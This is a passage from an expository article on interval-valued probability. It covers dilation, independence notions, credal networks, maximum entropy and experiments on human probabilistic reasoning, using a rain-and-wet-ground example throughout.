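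A prior of exactly 0.5 and a prior of [0, 1] also respond differently to evidence. One report from the rain sensor raises the first to 0.99 but leaves the second unchanged.

### When learning a fact widens the interval

Looking at the ground widened the interval for rain whether the ground was wet or dry, an effect called dilation. A more extreme example uses two coins. It goes back to Walley, and Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman discussed it in their 1993 paper on dilation.

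Two coins each land heads with probability exactly 1/2, but nothing is known about whether they are linked. They might be tossed separately, or some mechanism might make them always match or always differ. Let p be the probability that both land heads. Since each coin is fair, both land tails with probability p, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 1/2 − p.

| | Second coin heads | Second coin tails |
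|---|---|---|
| **First coin heads** | p | 1/2 − p |
| **First coin tails** | 1/2 − p | p |

Here p, the probability that both coins land heads, can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Before the first coin's result is known, the second has probability p + (1/2 − p) = 1/2 of landing heads, whatever p is. If the first coin lands heads, the probability that the second does too is p divided by 1/2, or 2p. If the first lands tails, the probability that the second lands heads is 1 − 2p. Both can be anything from 0 to 1, so learning either result for the first coin widens the probability of heads on the second from exactly 1/2 to [0, 1].

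Dilation lowers a statement's lower probability and raises its upper probability, so the observation must be evidence against the statement under some distributions in the credal set and evidence for it under others. In the coin example, these are the distributions under which the coins tend to differ and those under which they tend to match.

Suppose a ticket that pays 1 if the second coin lands heads costs 0.4. Before seeing the first coin, the person should buy the ticket, because it gains 0.1 on average under every distribution in the set. Once the person sees the first coin, the lower probability of heads on the second is 0, so nothing obliges them to buy at any positive price. Yet buying the ticket whatever the first coin shows still gains 0.1 on average. Someone who expects to turn the ticket down after looking could therefore reasonably pay a little to avoid seeing the first coin.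 This can't happen with exact probabilities. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that a person who maximizes expected gain never does worse, on average, by waiting for free evidence.

Defenders of interval probabilities reply that looking at the first coin destroys no information. The probability of heads on the second coin given heads on the first was already [0, 1] before the toss. The exact 1/2 was an average of two unknown numbers, 2p and 1 − 2p, and after the observation only one of them is relevant. This explains the widening well, but it doesn't remove the conflict between the plan made before looking and the later choice, and the intervals don't determine which one the person should follow.

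A person can detect dilation in advance by calculating the conclusion's interval for each possible observation. Information about how the two facts are connected reduces dilation. For example, if two fair coins are known to match between 40% and 60% of the time, the probability of heads on the second coin is also between 40% and 60%, whichever way the first coin lands.

### Is a wide interval a defect?

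Wallmann and Kleiter conclude that probability logic is too weak for practical decisions. Adding evidence often widens the interval or leaves it unchanged, and the theory has no rule for weighing the interval's width against the amount of information behind it. They suggest that keeping the number of premises small may often be rational.

Barrett and colleagues make a similar complaint about safety cases. Each added claim that is in any doubt lowers the final confidence, so a more thorough argument tends to score worse than a careless one. They report Bloomfield and Rushby's suggestion that assessors might raise the figures by hand to compensate.

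But leaving out a premise that an argument needs doesn't make the argument safer. The omission has the same effect on the sum as giving the premise a doubt of 0, so a shorter argument may score better because its author hasn't counted some of the doubts. Dropping a premise is harmless only if the conclusion follows without it, and then the whole-set method already gives the narrower interval. Splitting a claim into parts shouldn't lower the score much if the doubts about the parts are judged as carefully as the doubt about the whole.

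Attempts to get narrower intervals from the same information have a poor record. Bhardwaj and colleagues examined a standard model of how component failures are related. When the model is wrong, more data shrinks the margin of error around its estimate but not the error in the model, so with enough data its lower bound on reliability ends up above the true value and stays there. The wide interval avoids this problem because it assumes nothing about how the failures are related.

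So the width seems to accurately reflect what the premises leave open, and a narrower interval requires further premises. Wallmann and Kleiter accept much of this when they write that "probability logic is not decision theory". Their complaint is best read as a demand for more assumptions about dependence, though they warn that assuming independence is often unjustified.

The complaint has more force for people who must act now and can't get more information, but even a wide interval is often enough for them to decide. Suppose the damage from leaving the cushions on wet ground is four times as bad as the effort of bringing them indoors. Bringing them in is then better on average whenever the probability of wet ground is above 1/4. The interval [0.36, 0.98] lies entirely above 1/4, and so does the wider [0.3, 1], so either is enough to justify bringing them in.

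With [0, 1], neither choice is better under every distribution. The gardener can follow a rule, such as avoiding the worst possible outcome, and bring the cushions in. Another gardener might risk the damage to save the effort. Both choices fit the interval, and no calculation from the premises could decide between them, because the gardeners differ only in how cautious they are.

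## Adding assumptions to narrow the interval

The interval [0.36, 0.98] for wet ground is wide because the premises don't constrain how likely the ground is to be wet on days without rain. Narrowing the interval requires adding a premise, which removes distributions from the credal set. A false premise may remove the distribution that fits the actual weather, and the new interval can then exclude the true probability of wet ground.

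### Estimating the missing probability

The most direct assumption to add is an estimate of P(W|not-R), the probability that the ground gets wet without rain. Suppose the gardener thinks that the sprinkler or the dew wets the ground on 5% to 20% of rainless days. By the law of total probability, P(W) is then at least 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39 and at most 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.65.

The upper probability of rain, 0.6, now affects the result. It had no effect before because the ground could be wet more often on rainless days than on rainy ones. Now that at most 20% of rainless days are wet, a higher probability of rain raises the upper bound on P(W). If the upper probability of rain were 0.7, that bound would be 0.725. In general, the upper probability of rain matters whenever the upper limit on P(W|not-R) is below the upper limit on P(W|R).

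The estimate helps even more in finding the probability that it rained, given that the ground is wet. At the lower end, the odds on rain are 0.4 to 0.6, and wet ground is at least 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as probable with rain as without it, so the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. At the upper end, the odds on rain are 1.5 to 1 and the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the odds become 28.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.97.

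| What the gardener adds about P(W\|not-R) | P(W) | P(R\|W) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | [0.36, 0.98] | [0.375, 1] |
| At most 0.5 | [0.36, 0.77] | [0.55, 1] |
| Between 0.05 and 0.2 | [0.39, 0.65] | [0.75, 0.97] |
| Exactly 0.1 | [0.42, 0.61] | [0.86, 0.93] |

Most of the narrowing comes from the upper limit on P(W|not-R), so the gardener can narrow the interval most by estimating how often, at most, the ground gets wet without rain. Even a rough limit such as "no more than half the time" removes a third of the width. Once P(W|not-R) is known exactly, nearly all the remaining width comes from the weather forecast.

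The estimate can be wrong, for example if the gardener has forgotten that a neighbour's hose runs across the lawn. Suppose rain has probability 0.5 and wets the ground nine times in ten, but the ground also gets wet on half of the rainless days. Then P(W) is 0.70 and P(R|W) is 0.64. Both lie outside the narrowed intervals but inside the intervals obtained without the estimate, [0.36, 0.98] and [0.375, 1].

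Walley gives a formula for more than two kinds of day, as when the gardener separates rainless days with the sprinkler on from rainless days with it off.

| Kind of day | Probability of this kind | Probability of wet ground |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.9, 0.95] |
| Sprinkler, no rain | [0.1, 0.3] | [0.8, 0.9] |
| Neither | [0.2, 0.5] | [0, 0.05] |

The lowest probabilities of the three kinds of day add up to 0.7, which leaves 0.3 to distribute. P(W) is largest when the wettest kind of day gets as much of this 0.3 as its limit allows and the next wettest gets the rest. Rainy days get 0.2 and sprinkler days get 0.1, so P(W) is at most 0.57 + 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.76. P(W) is smallest when the driest kind gets all 0.3, so it is at least 0.36 + 0.08 = 0.44. Multiplying the upper values for each kind of day and adding the products would give 0.865, which is too high because the upper probabilities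 of the three kinds add up to 1.4.

### A judgement without numbers

A gardener who can't put any number on P(W|not-R) may still be sure that rain doesn't make wet ground less likely, so P(W|not-R) is at most P(W|R). P(W) is a weighted average of the two, so it can't exceed 0.95, and the interval becomes [0.36, 0.95]. The gain is small because the judgement is still consistent with a sprinkler running on nearly every rainless day.

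The assumption narrows the interval more for inferences from the state of the ground back to rain. Without it, wet ground could be slight evidence against rain, and dry ground could be strong evidence for rain.

| Observation | P(R) with no added premise | P(R) if rain doesn't make wet ground less likely |
|---|---|---|
| None | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.4, 0.6] |
| Wet ground | [0.375, 1] | [0.4, 1] |
| Dry ground | [0.03, 1] | [0.03, 0.6] |

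Under this judgement, wet ground can only raise the probability of rain and dry ground can only lower it. If the judgement is wrong, the bounds for wet ground move by at most 0.03, but the bounds for dry ground can be completely wrong. If a sprinkler runs on every rainless day, the ground is dry only on rainy days, so dry ground makes rain certain.

The same kind of judgement can make an uninformative inference informative. If the ground is wet with probability at least 0.9 given rain, and the path is slippery with probability at least 0.8 given wet ground, the probability of a slippery path given rain can be anything from 0 to 1. If we also assume that rain doesn't make a wet path less likely to be slippery, the path is slippery with probability at least 0.8 given both rain and wet ground. This is the premise that gave a lower bound of 0.72 by the Cut rule. Walley points out that people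 often reach this bound by assuming that rain and slipperiness are independent given the state of the ground. The weaker judgement gives the same lower bound, so there is no need to assume independence.

An added assumption can make the interval badly wrong, as it does for the gardener who never runs the sprinkler in the rain. If we assume that rain doesn't make the sprinkler less likely on wet days, we get a probability of at least 0.9 that the sprinkler is on when it rains, but in that gardener's record the probability was 0.

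Walley offers a numerical alternative, which is to set a minimum for P(R|W). This limits the exceptions, as it did in Lukasiewicz's trees. Even a very low minimum can give the conclusion a high lower bound. If rain is certain to wet the ground, and wet ground makes the path slippery with probability at least 0.999, then a P(R|W) of at least 0.01 makes the probability of a slippery path given rain at least 0.9.

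### Assuming independence

In ordinary probability theory, two events are independent when the probability that both occur is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose the sprinkler is the only thing besides rain that wets the ground, and that it runs on between 5% and 20% of days. Without an assumption about how the sprinkler and rain are related, P(W) lies in [0.36, 0.77]. If they are independent, the sprinkler also runs on between 5% and 20% of rainless days, so P(W) lies in [0.39, 0.65], as before.

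But most gardeners water the lawn when it hasn't rained. If the probability of rain is 0.6 and the sprinkler runs on 20% of days, all of them rainless, then it runs on half of the rainless days. P(W) can then be 0.77, above the 0.65 that independence allows.

Assuming independence has a much larger effect on long lists. Suppose a garden party needs ten things to go right, each with probability 0.9. The probability that all ten do could be anything from 0 to 0.9. If they are independent, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Wrongly assuming independence can make the estimate too low or too high. If the ten things fail only when a storm makes them all fail together, the probability is 0.9, and if no two ever fail on the same day, it is 0. For backups, the dangerous error is underestimating the chance that they all fail. Two pumps that each fail with probability 0.1 both fail with probability 0.01 if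 they are independent, but with probability 0.1 if they fail only when a shared power supply does.

A narrow interval doesn't show that the assumption behind it is a good one. The premises about rain are consistent with rain and wet ground being independent, which would mean that rain makes no difference to the probability that the ground gets wet. P(W) would then lie in [0.9, 0.95], the narrowest interval for P(W) in these examples, even though the assumption is implausible.

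Walley accepts that moderately complex expert systems need assumptions of this kind to reach useful conclusions. Many such systems assume that two statements are independent when nobody has said how they are related. Walley asks that these systems show their default assumptions, let the user remove them, and calculate the conclusions with and without them.

### Two meanings of independence

With exact probabilities, rain and the sprinkler are independent if the probability of both is the product of their individual probabilities or, equivalently, if learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. With interval probabilities, these two conditions are not equivalent.

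On the first meaning, called strong independence, the credal set is built from candidate distributions that all satisfy the product rule. On Walley's meaning, often called epistemic independence, learning whether one event occurred leaves the lower and upper probabilities of the other unchanged. This is a condition on the bounds, so individual distributions in the set can violate the product rule.

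Walley's example has two unreliable witnesses. Suppose one neighbour reports that it rained in the night and another reports that the sprinkler ran, each with a credibility of 1/2. This means that each neighbour saw the event with probability 1/2 and otherwise saw nothing, in which case the report is no evidence either way. Rain and the sprinkler therefore each have the interval [1/2, 1]. The problem is to find the probability that the reports are both true or both false.

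If we assume nothing about how the two events are related, the answer is [0, 1], because the sprinkler might run exactly when it doesn't rain.

Let rain have probability x and the sprinkler probability y. Under the product rule, the reports are both true or both false with probability xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). This equals 1/2 when x is 1/2, whatever y is, and it is never below 1/2 when x and y are both at least 1/2. The interval is therefore [1/2, 1].

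Walley's meaning gives [1/3, 1]. The lower bound comes from this distribution:

| | Sprinkler ran | Sprinkler did not run |
|---|---|---|
| **It rained** | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **It did not rain** | 1/3 | 0 |

Here rain has probability 2/3 overall, 1/2 if the sprinkler ran, and 1 if it didn't. The two events are therefore dependent, so the product rule would exclude this distribution. Walley's condition allows it because 1/2 and 1 both lie within the original interval for rain, and the sprinkler's probabilities given rain and given no rain also lie within its original interval.

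A third method, Dempster's rule from the theory of belief functions, gives [1/4, 1]. It multiplies the two credibilities, so the probability that both neighbours saw what they reported is 1/4, and agreement is certain only in that case. All three methods give the same interval, [1/4, 1], for the probability that both events occurred, so the choice of method affects only some answers.

Dempster's rule also needs its own independence assumption. Learning whether one neighbour's report was correct must not change the probability that the other's was correct, even after the person has heard both. Walley notes that this assumption fails when two detailed reports match, because learning that one is correct then makes the other more likely to be correct.

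De Cooman, Miranda and Zaffalon argue in *Independent Natural Extension* that Walley's meaning of independence suits expert opinion better. An expert who says that the sprinkler has no bearing on rain is describing the effect of new information, not claiming that a true distribution exists and obeys the product rule. Assuming this as well may lead to stronger conclusions than the expert would accept.

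The argument is convincing for a judgement based only on opinion. It is less convincing when the reason for assuming independence is physical, as with two coins tossed by different people in different rooms. Every reasonable distribution for the coins should then obey the product rule, so using Walley's weaker condition ignores something the person knows.

Neither meaning describes a person who only knows of no connection between two events. The two fair coins that might always match or always differ fail both tests, because learning how the first landed changes the interval for the second.

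### Credal networks

When there are many statements, drawing the independence assumptions is easier than listing them. In a Bayesian network, each statement is a point, with arrows to the statements it directly influences. Given the truth or falsity of the statements with arrows into it, a statement is independent of all others except those that can be reached from it by following arrows. Each statement has exact probabilities conditional on the statements with arrows into it. A credal network has the same structure but allows these probabilities to be intervals or other credal sets.

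*30 Years of Credal Networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2021) illustrates the need for interval-valued probabilities with a 1951 American intelligence report on whether the Soviet Union would attack Yugoslavia. The report called an attack "a serious possibility". When asked for a number, the analysts who wrote it could agree only on a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

In the rain example, the network might have an arrow from rain to wet ground and another from wet ground to a slippery path. This structure adds the assumption that once a person knows whether the ground is wet, learning whether it rained doesn't change the probability that the path is slippery. The assumption doesn't change the interval for a slippery path, because the earlier method of joining two distributions along a chain already produced a distribution with this property. It does make the probability of a slippery path given rain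 at least 0.72, the same bound as under the weaker judgement about rain and wet paths.

The network also has to specify which kind of independence applies. Suppose the probability of rain is in [0.4, 0.6] in each of two towns, and a match goes ahead only if exactly one of them gets rain.

| Assumption about the two towns | Probability that exactly one gets rain |
|---|---|
| None | [0, 1] |
| Independent in Walley's sense | [0.4, 0.6] |
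| Product rule, two separate unknown probabilities | [0.48, 0.52] |
| Product rule, one unknown probability for both towns | [0.48, 0.5] |

Walley's meaning gives [0.4, 0.6] because, whatever happens in the first town, the chance that the second differs is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the towns are close together and always share their weather, the chance that their weather differs is 0, so every interval except the first is wrong.

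Mauá, de Campos and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic Inference in Credal Networks*, use a network of the same form and compare how hard the bounds are to compute under the two meanings. In a tree, where each statement has at most one arrow into it, Walley's approach allows fast calculation, provided the condition runs in the direction of the arrows. De Cooman, De Bock and Van Camp, in *Recent advances in imprecise-probabilistic graphical models*, describe an algorithm whose running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of statements. Mauá and colleagues prove that under the product rule the problem is NP-hard even for trees in which one variable has three possible values and all the others have two. They also prove that both meanings give the same bounds in a tree when nothing has been observed, so in that case the faster calculation also gives the product-rule bounds.

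Recent work still uses both the product rule and approximations to it. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (2025), which applies credal networks to privacy, adopts the product rule as a practical choice and notes that there are others. Sangalli and colleagues tested their approximation with belief functions on randomly generated chains. When each variable had two possible values, its intervals were on average 19% wider than the product-rule intervals after one step and about 40% wider far along the chain.

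The difference between the last two rows of the table is easy to overlook. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a programming language that makes the programmer state it. Every unknown probability has a name. Choices with the same name share one unknown value, and choices with different names have separate ones. If two combined pieces of a program happen to use the same name, they won't run until the programmer renames one, because otherwise they would be linked by accident. In one example, a robot makes two moves, each succeeding with a probability in [0.6, 0.9]. With separate names, the probability that both succeed is in [0.36, 0.81].

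### Choosing a single distribution

A person can also apply a rule that selects one distribution from the credal set, instead of adding a premise about the weather. The best-known rule is to maximise entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the possible cases. This rule is appealing because the most even distribution seems to add the least to the premises.

Suppose that P(R) is exactly 0.5 and P(W|R) is exactly 0.9. Rain with wet ground then has probability 0.45 and rain with dry ground has probability 0.05, and P(W) can be anywhere in [0.45, 0.95]. Maximizing entropy splits the remaining 0.5 evenly between wet and dry ground without rain, so P(W) is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

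Another approach is to put a probability distribution, called a second-order distribution, on the unknown probability. If every value of P(W|not-R) from 0 to 1 is equally likely, its average is 0.5, so P(W) is again 0.70.

The agreement is a coincidence of this example. With the original intervals, [0.4, 0.6] for rain and [0.9, 0.95] for wet ground given rain, a uniform distribution over each of the three unknown values gives P(W) = 0.71, while maximum entropy gives 0.66. Maximum entropy also sets the probability of rain at 0.41, near the bottom of the forecast's range. Giving more probability to rainless days raises the entropy because the state of the ground is less predictable on those days, so the low value doesn't reflect any evidence that rain is unlikely.

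The maximum entropy result, like the result of assigning 0.5 to an unknown probability, depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. If the gardener lists "wet from the sprinkler" and "wet from dew" as separate cases, maximum entropy gives a third of the rainless probability to each of these and to dry ground. With P(R) at 0.5 and P(W|R) at 0.9, P(W) then rises from 0.70 to 0.78 without any new evidence.

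Walley objects that any such choice is arbitrary and hides how little the person knows. In the football example, maximum entropy gives a win, a draw and a loss a probability of 1/3 each. The result would be the same for someone who had made no judgements, so it doesn't reflect the person's three judgements. A uniform distribution over the credal set instead gives a win a probability of 0.44.

A reader can't tell from the result whether the choice is wrong. If a gardener's ground never gets wet without rain, P(W) is 0.45, but someone who sees only 0.70 can't tell that 0.45 was possible.

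Many decisions don't require a single probability, although its defenders argue that people have to act and need one to choose an action by its expected gain. Walley's rule discards any action that another action beats under every distribution in the set, and leaves the choice among the rest open. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) belongs to a line of work that instead ranks choices by their lowest expected value over a set of models.

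These rules can disagree with maximum entropy. Suppose an awning costs 80 to hire and prevents damage of 100 if the ground gets wet. At the maximum-entropy value of P(W), 0.70, the expected damage is 70, so the gardener shouldn't hire it. With the interval [0.45, 0.95], the expected damage could be as high as 95, so a gardener who wants to limit the worst expected loss should hire it.

The reply is harder to answer when choices come one after another. Suppose a ticket that pays 1 if the ground gets wet costs 0.5, and an hour later a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry is offered for 0.4. Someone whose intervals are [0.45, 0.95] for wet ground and [0.05, 0.55] for dry ground may reasonably decline each ticket. But the two together cost 0.9 and always pay 1, so declining both gives up a guaranteed gain of 0.1. Anyone with a single probability for wet ground would have bought at least one ticket.

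If both tickets are offered together, Walley's rule solves the problem, since buying both beats buying neither in every case. If they are offered separately, the person can avoid the loss by remembering the first decision. Declining the first ticket makes sense only under distributions that give wet ground a probability of 0.5 or less, and all of those favor buying the second. So a person needs to keep later choices consistent with earlier ones, but doesn't need to start from 0.70. Someone who needs a single number, for example to fill in a form, can give 0.70 alongside the interval and name the rule that produced it.

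### A conditional between the two readings

Jahn and Scheutz study a different kind of assumption, about what the number attached to an "if" premise means. Their combined conditional has a parameter γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, and its probability is

(P(R and W) + γP(not-R)) / (P(R) + γP(not-R)).

The combined conditional counts a proportion γ of the groundskeeper's 50 days without rain as successes and leaves out the rest. Its probability is the conditional probability P(W|R) when γ is 0 and the probability of the material conditional when γ is 1. When γ is 0.5, the record gives (45 + 25)/(50 + 25), or about 0.93.

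Modus ponens then gives bounds that are weighted averages of the bounds under the two readings.

| γ | Probability from the groundskeeper's record | P(W) when the "if" premise is in [0.9, 0.95] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | [0.36, 0.98] |
| 0.5 | 0.93 | [0.33, 0.965] |
| 1 | 0.95 | [0.3, 0.95] |

The combined conditional therefore doesn't narrow the interval much for any γ. Both ends move down as γ rises, but the width stays above 0.6 because the days without rain remain unassessed.

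Jahn and Scheutz also interpret γ as the proportion of rainless days on which a sensor gives a false alarm, assuming it always reports rain when it rains. The combined conditional is then the probability that "not-R or W" is true, given that the sensor reports rain. If the sensor gives a false alarm on 10 of the groundskeeper's 50 rainless days, γ is 0.2. The sensor reports rain on 60 days, and "not-R or W" is true on 55 of them, so the combined conditional is about 0.92.

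A person who hears the sensor usually wants the probability that the ground is wet, and 0.92 is only an upper limit on that, because "Not-R or W" is true on every false-alarm day whether or not the ground is wet. The ground was wet on at least 45 of the 60 days and may also have been wet on any number of the 10 false-alarm days, so the probability of wet ground given a report of rain is in [0.75, 0.92].

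They suggest that a rule-based system could set γ according to the amount of data behind each rule, high for rules based on few cases and near 0 for rules with plenty. Raising γ does make the lower bound more cautious, moving it from 0.36 to 0.3. But it also lowers the upper bound from 0.98 to 0.95, and scarce data about rainy days is no reason to think wet ground less likely. If the groundskeeper had seen only a few rainy days, a wider interval for P(W|R) would express this better. With [0.7, 0.99], for example, P(W) lies in [0.28, 0.996], which extends further at both ends.

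## How people estimate interval conclusions

The intervals for rain and for wet ground given rain would usually come from a person, such as the groundskeeper. Many people would also estimate the probability of wet ground without calculating it. Psychologists have tested how close such estimates come to the correct bounds.

### Estimating a lower and an upper bound

In the first of three experiments on this question, published in 2007, Pfeifer and Kleiter gave thirty students in Salzburg problems about a car park. In one problem, exactly 90% of the cars are red and exactly 80% of the red cars have two doors, and the students had to estimate what percentage of all the cars have two doors. This is modus ponens with proportions. The correct answer is 72% to 82%, because anywhere from none to all of the cars that aren't red could have two doors. The students could answer with a single percentage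 or with "at least" and "at most".

Fifteen students solved eleven problems of this kind. The other fifteen solved problems on denying the antecedent, the invalid inference from "no rain" to "dry ground". In these problems, the second premise gave the share of cars that are not red, and the question was how many cars do not have two doors.

The second experiment used a story about skiers with red caps in a cable car and sixty students, thirty for each inference. The table gives some of the results from the two experiments.

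| Inference | Percentages in the premises | Correct interval | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 80 and 90 | 72 to 82 | 76 to 83 |
| Modus ponens | 40 and 40 | 16 to 76 | 25 to 64 |
| Modus ponens | 70 and 50 | 35 to 85 | 43 to 55 |
| Denying the antecedent | 80 and 90 | 2 to 92 | 27 to 64 |
| Denying the antecedent | 100 and 100 | 0 to 100 | 10 to 37 |

Pfeifer and Kleiter counted an answer as coherent if both ends lay inside the correct interval, give or take five percentage points. In the first experiment, 63% of the answers for modus ponens and 41% of those for denying the antecedent were coherent, excluding problems whose correct interval came close to 0% or 100%. In the second, the shares were 85% and 57%. Pfeifer and Kleiter attribute the improvement to the second experiment's cable car, which is easier to picture than the first's car park. But the percentages in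 the problems also changed, so either change could explain the improvement.

These shares overstate how well the students did, because an answer can lie inside the correct interval without matching it. When the correct interval is 35% to 85%, "exactly 60%" counts as coherent, even though the premises also allow every other value in that range. In the second experiment, more than half of the answers to the modus ponens problems with uncertain premises were single percentages. Across the ten such problems in the first experiment, the average answer was 24 points wide and the average correct interval was 35. For denying the antecedent, the average answer was 35 points wide and the average correct interval was 65. Almost nobody gave an interval that was too wide at both ends, so people's estimates are usually more precise than the premises justify. Some students may have had a range in mind and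 given a typical value to keep the task simple, but there is no way to tell from the answers alone.

Many students also failed to recognise a vacuous interval. If every red car has two doors and no car is red, the percentage of cars with two doors could be anything from 0% to 100%. Only four of the fifteen students in the first experiment gave this full range, and nine answered 0%. In the second experiment, fourteen of thirty gave the full range. With modus ponens, every student answered 100% when both premises were certain.

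The second experiment also asked each student the opposite question: how many of the people in the cable car do not wear a red cap? The upper bound for one question should equal 100% minus the lower bound for the other. On the two modus ponens problems with uncertain premises, sixteen and fifteen of the thirty students met this condition exactly for both bounds. Pfeifer and Kleiter found the agreement surprising, but many students gave single percentages, and anyone who answers "60%" to one question can meet the condition by subtracting to get "40%" for the other. On the two denying the antecedent problems, where single percentages were rarer, ten of the thirty students met the condition on one problem and none on the other.

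### Premises that are ranges

Florian Bauerecker ran the third experiment for a master's thesis, and Pfeifer and Kleiter report the answers of forty participants. In one problem, Claudia, who works for a blood donation service, is 60% certain that if donated blood belongs to group 0, it is Rhesus-positive. She is also more than 75% certain that the blood belongs to group 0. Participants had to say how certain she should be that it is Rhesus-positive. The correct answer is 45% to 70%, the same as if she were exactly 75% certain of the blood group, because the upper bound of that premise does not affect the answer.

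| Certainty of the "if" premise | Certainty of group 0 | Correct interval | Average answer | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | 45 to 70 | 47 to 60 | 25 of 40 |
| 60 | 75 to 100 | 45 to 70 | 45 to 72 | 16 of 40 |
| 75 | 60 | 45 to 85 | 46 to 60 | 29 of 40 |
| 75 to 100 | 60 | 45 to 100 | 43 to 72 | 32 of 40 |

Replacing 75% with a range raised participants' average upper estimate by about 12 points, whichever premise had the range. The correct upper bound stays the same when the range is on the blood group and rises by 15 points when it is on the "if" premise. Participants therefore seem to have responded to the presence of a range without working out its effect.

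Participants did not just replace the range with its midpoint. Someone who read "75 to 100" as about 88 should have lowered the upper estimate to 65%. Pfeifer and Kleiter suggest that people assume an experimenter mentions only what matters, so they take a range in a premise as a hint to widen their answer. The equal widening fits this explanation, but both ranges ended at 100%, so we can't tell from this experiment how people would treat a forecast of 0.4 to 0.6.

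The correct lower bound was 45% in all four problems, and the average lower estimates were all within two points of it. Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 points, so a typical participant was not this accurate. The first experiment varied the correct lower bound, and its average lower estimates for modus ponens followed the correct values almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). For denying the antecedent, the average upper estimates had no useful relation to the correct ones (a correlation of −0.20).

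### Estimates from people's own beliefs

Outside the laboratory, people usually have to judge the probabilities of premises themselves. In *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, Evans, Thompson and Over (2015) asked 46 students in Canada for their own probabilities, using 48 conditionals about current affairs, such as the claim that skin cancer will become less common if more people use sunscreen. Half rated the conditionals, their parts and the negations of those parts as separate statements in random order. The other half saw the premises and conclusion of each inference together.

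A random answer is more likely to fall inside a wide interval. If the premises allow a conclusion any probability from 0.3 to 0.9, a random answer will be coherent 60% of the time. Evans and colleagues therefore subtracted the width of each interval from the rate of coherent answers. Students who saw whole inferences gave a coherent probability for the conclusion 62% of the time, 9 points above chance. Students who rated scattered statements did so 51% of the time, only 2 points above chance.

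In *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model*, Singmann, Klauer and Over (2014) showed thirty participants the probabilities they had given the premises before asking them about the conclusion.

| Inference | Coherent answers | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | 87% | 45% |
| Denying the antecedent | 60% | 46% |
| Affirming the consequent | 60% | 58% |
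| Modus tollens | 63% | 65% |

Coherence was clearly above chance only for modus ponens. In the Canadian experiment, students who saw whole inferences were also more coherent than chance on the two invalid forms, but less coherent than chance on modus tollens. Evans and colleagues suggest that people may take a causal "if p then q" to imply "if q then p" as well, which would turn affirming the consequent into modus ponens. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* (2020) reports that coherence was above chance for most of the conditional inferences tested, however believable the premises were.

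Both Evans and colleagues and Singmann and colleagues asked people only for single numbers. Their results show whether a person's estimate is consistent with their other beliefs, but not whether the person knows how wide the range of possible values is.

The Canadian students also gave probabilities for statements and their negations that added up to less than 1, averaging 0.52 for plain statements and 0.39 for negated ones. Evans and colleagues conclude that people underestimate negated statements, perhaps because a statement like "class sizes are not reduced" doesn't name the possibilities it covers (they grow, or they stay the same). The sum alone doesn't prove this, since the students could have underestimated the plain statements instead. Cautious students may also have reported something closer to a lower probability. A sum of 0.91 would then not be an error, because the lower probabilities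 of a statement and its negation can add up to less than 1, whereas exact probabilities must add up to 1.

### What people mean by the probability of an "if" statement

Singmann and colleagues also tested how people interpret "if". For "If Greece leaves the Euro then Italy will too", for example, participants rated the statement itself, the probability that Italy leaves given that Greece leaves (the conditional probability), the probability that both leave, and the probability that Greece stays or Italy leaves (the material conditional). Ratings of the "if" statement correlated at 0.84 with the conditional probability and 0.09 with the material conditional. In a statistical model that included all the ratings, only the conditional probability helped predict ratings of the "if" statement.

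However, the participants were poor judges of the material conditional. Across all the conditionals, they gave "p and q" an average probability of 0.54 and "not-p or q" only 0.42, although the first entails the second. Errors this large could have lowered the correlation.

In *Bayesian reasoning with ifs and ands and ors*, Cruz, Baratgin and colleagues (2015) avoid negated "or" statements in half of their problems. They compare the statement that Linda votes Labour or Green with the statement that, if she doesn't vote Labour, she votes Green. The two have the same probability under the material reading, but under the conditional probability reading the "if" statement can't be the more probable one. The answers of 871 online participants fitted the conditional probability reading more often than chance would predict, even when the researchers left out everyone who gave the two statements the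 same number. Seeing the statements as an inference made no difference here, perhaps because inferences with one premise are simple enough without that help.

In a smaller experiment with 48 students in France, a description distorted estimates for "and" statements. After reading a sketch of Linda that suggests she is a feminist, students tended to rate "Linda is a feminist and a banker" as more probable than "Linda is a banker", even when asked to infer the second statement from the first.

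Recent work has narrowed the disagreement over the probability of "if" statements. The theory of mental models, which explains reasoning by the possibilities people picture, used to equate the probability of an "if" statement with that of the material conditional. *Reasoning about possibilities* (2024), which defends the theory, equates that probability with the conditional probability instead.

Researchers still disagree about how people judge "if" statements whose condition is irrelevant to the conclusion. A person may be certain that the sun will rise tomorrow, and so certain that it will rise given rain, but still hesitate over "if it rains tomorrow, the sun will rise". Experiments from 2016 found that people's ratings of "if" statements depend on whether the condition is a reason for the conclusion. Zhan and Wang argued in 2025 that probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 might have produced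 this effect. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Comment on: Probabilities of conditionals*, reanalysed the data and found that the effect remained. The earlier analysis used a statistical model for counts of successes, which doesn't suit percentage ratings, and based its conclusion on 31% of the observations. *Causal Conditionals, Tendency Causal Claims and Statistical Relevance* (2024) found no such effect in its first experiment after accounting for conditional probability. But participants in that experiment judged whether conditionals are true, and Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer claim the effect only for judgements of how probable or acceptable they are.

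### Reasoning from dry ground to no rain

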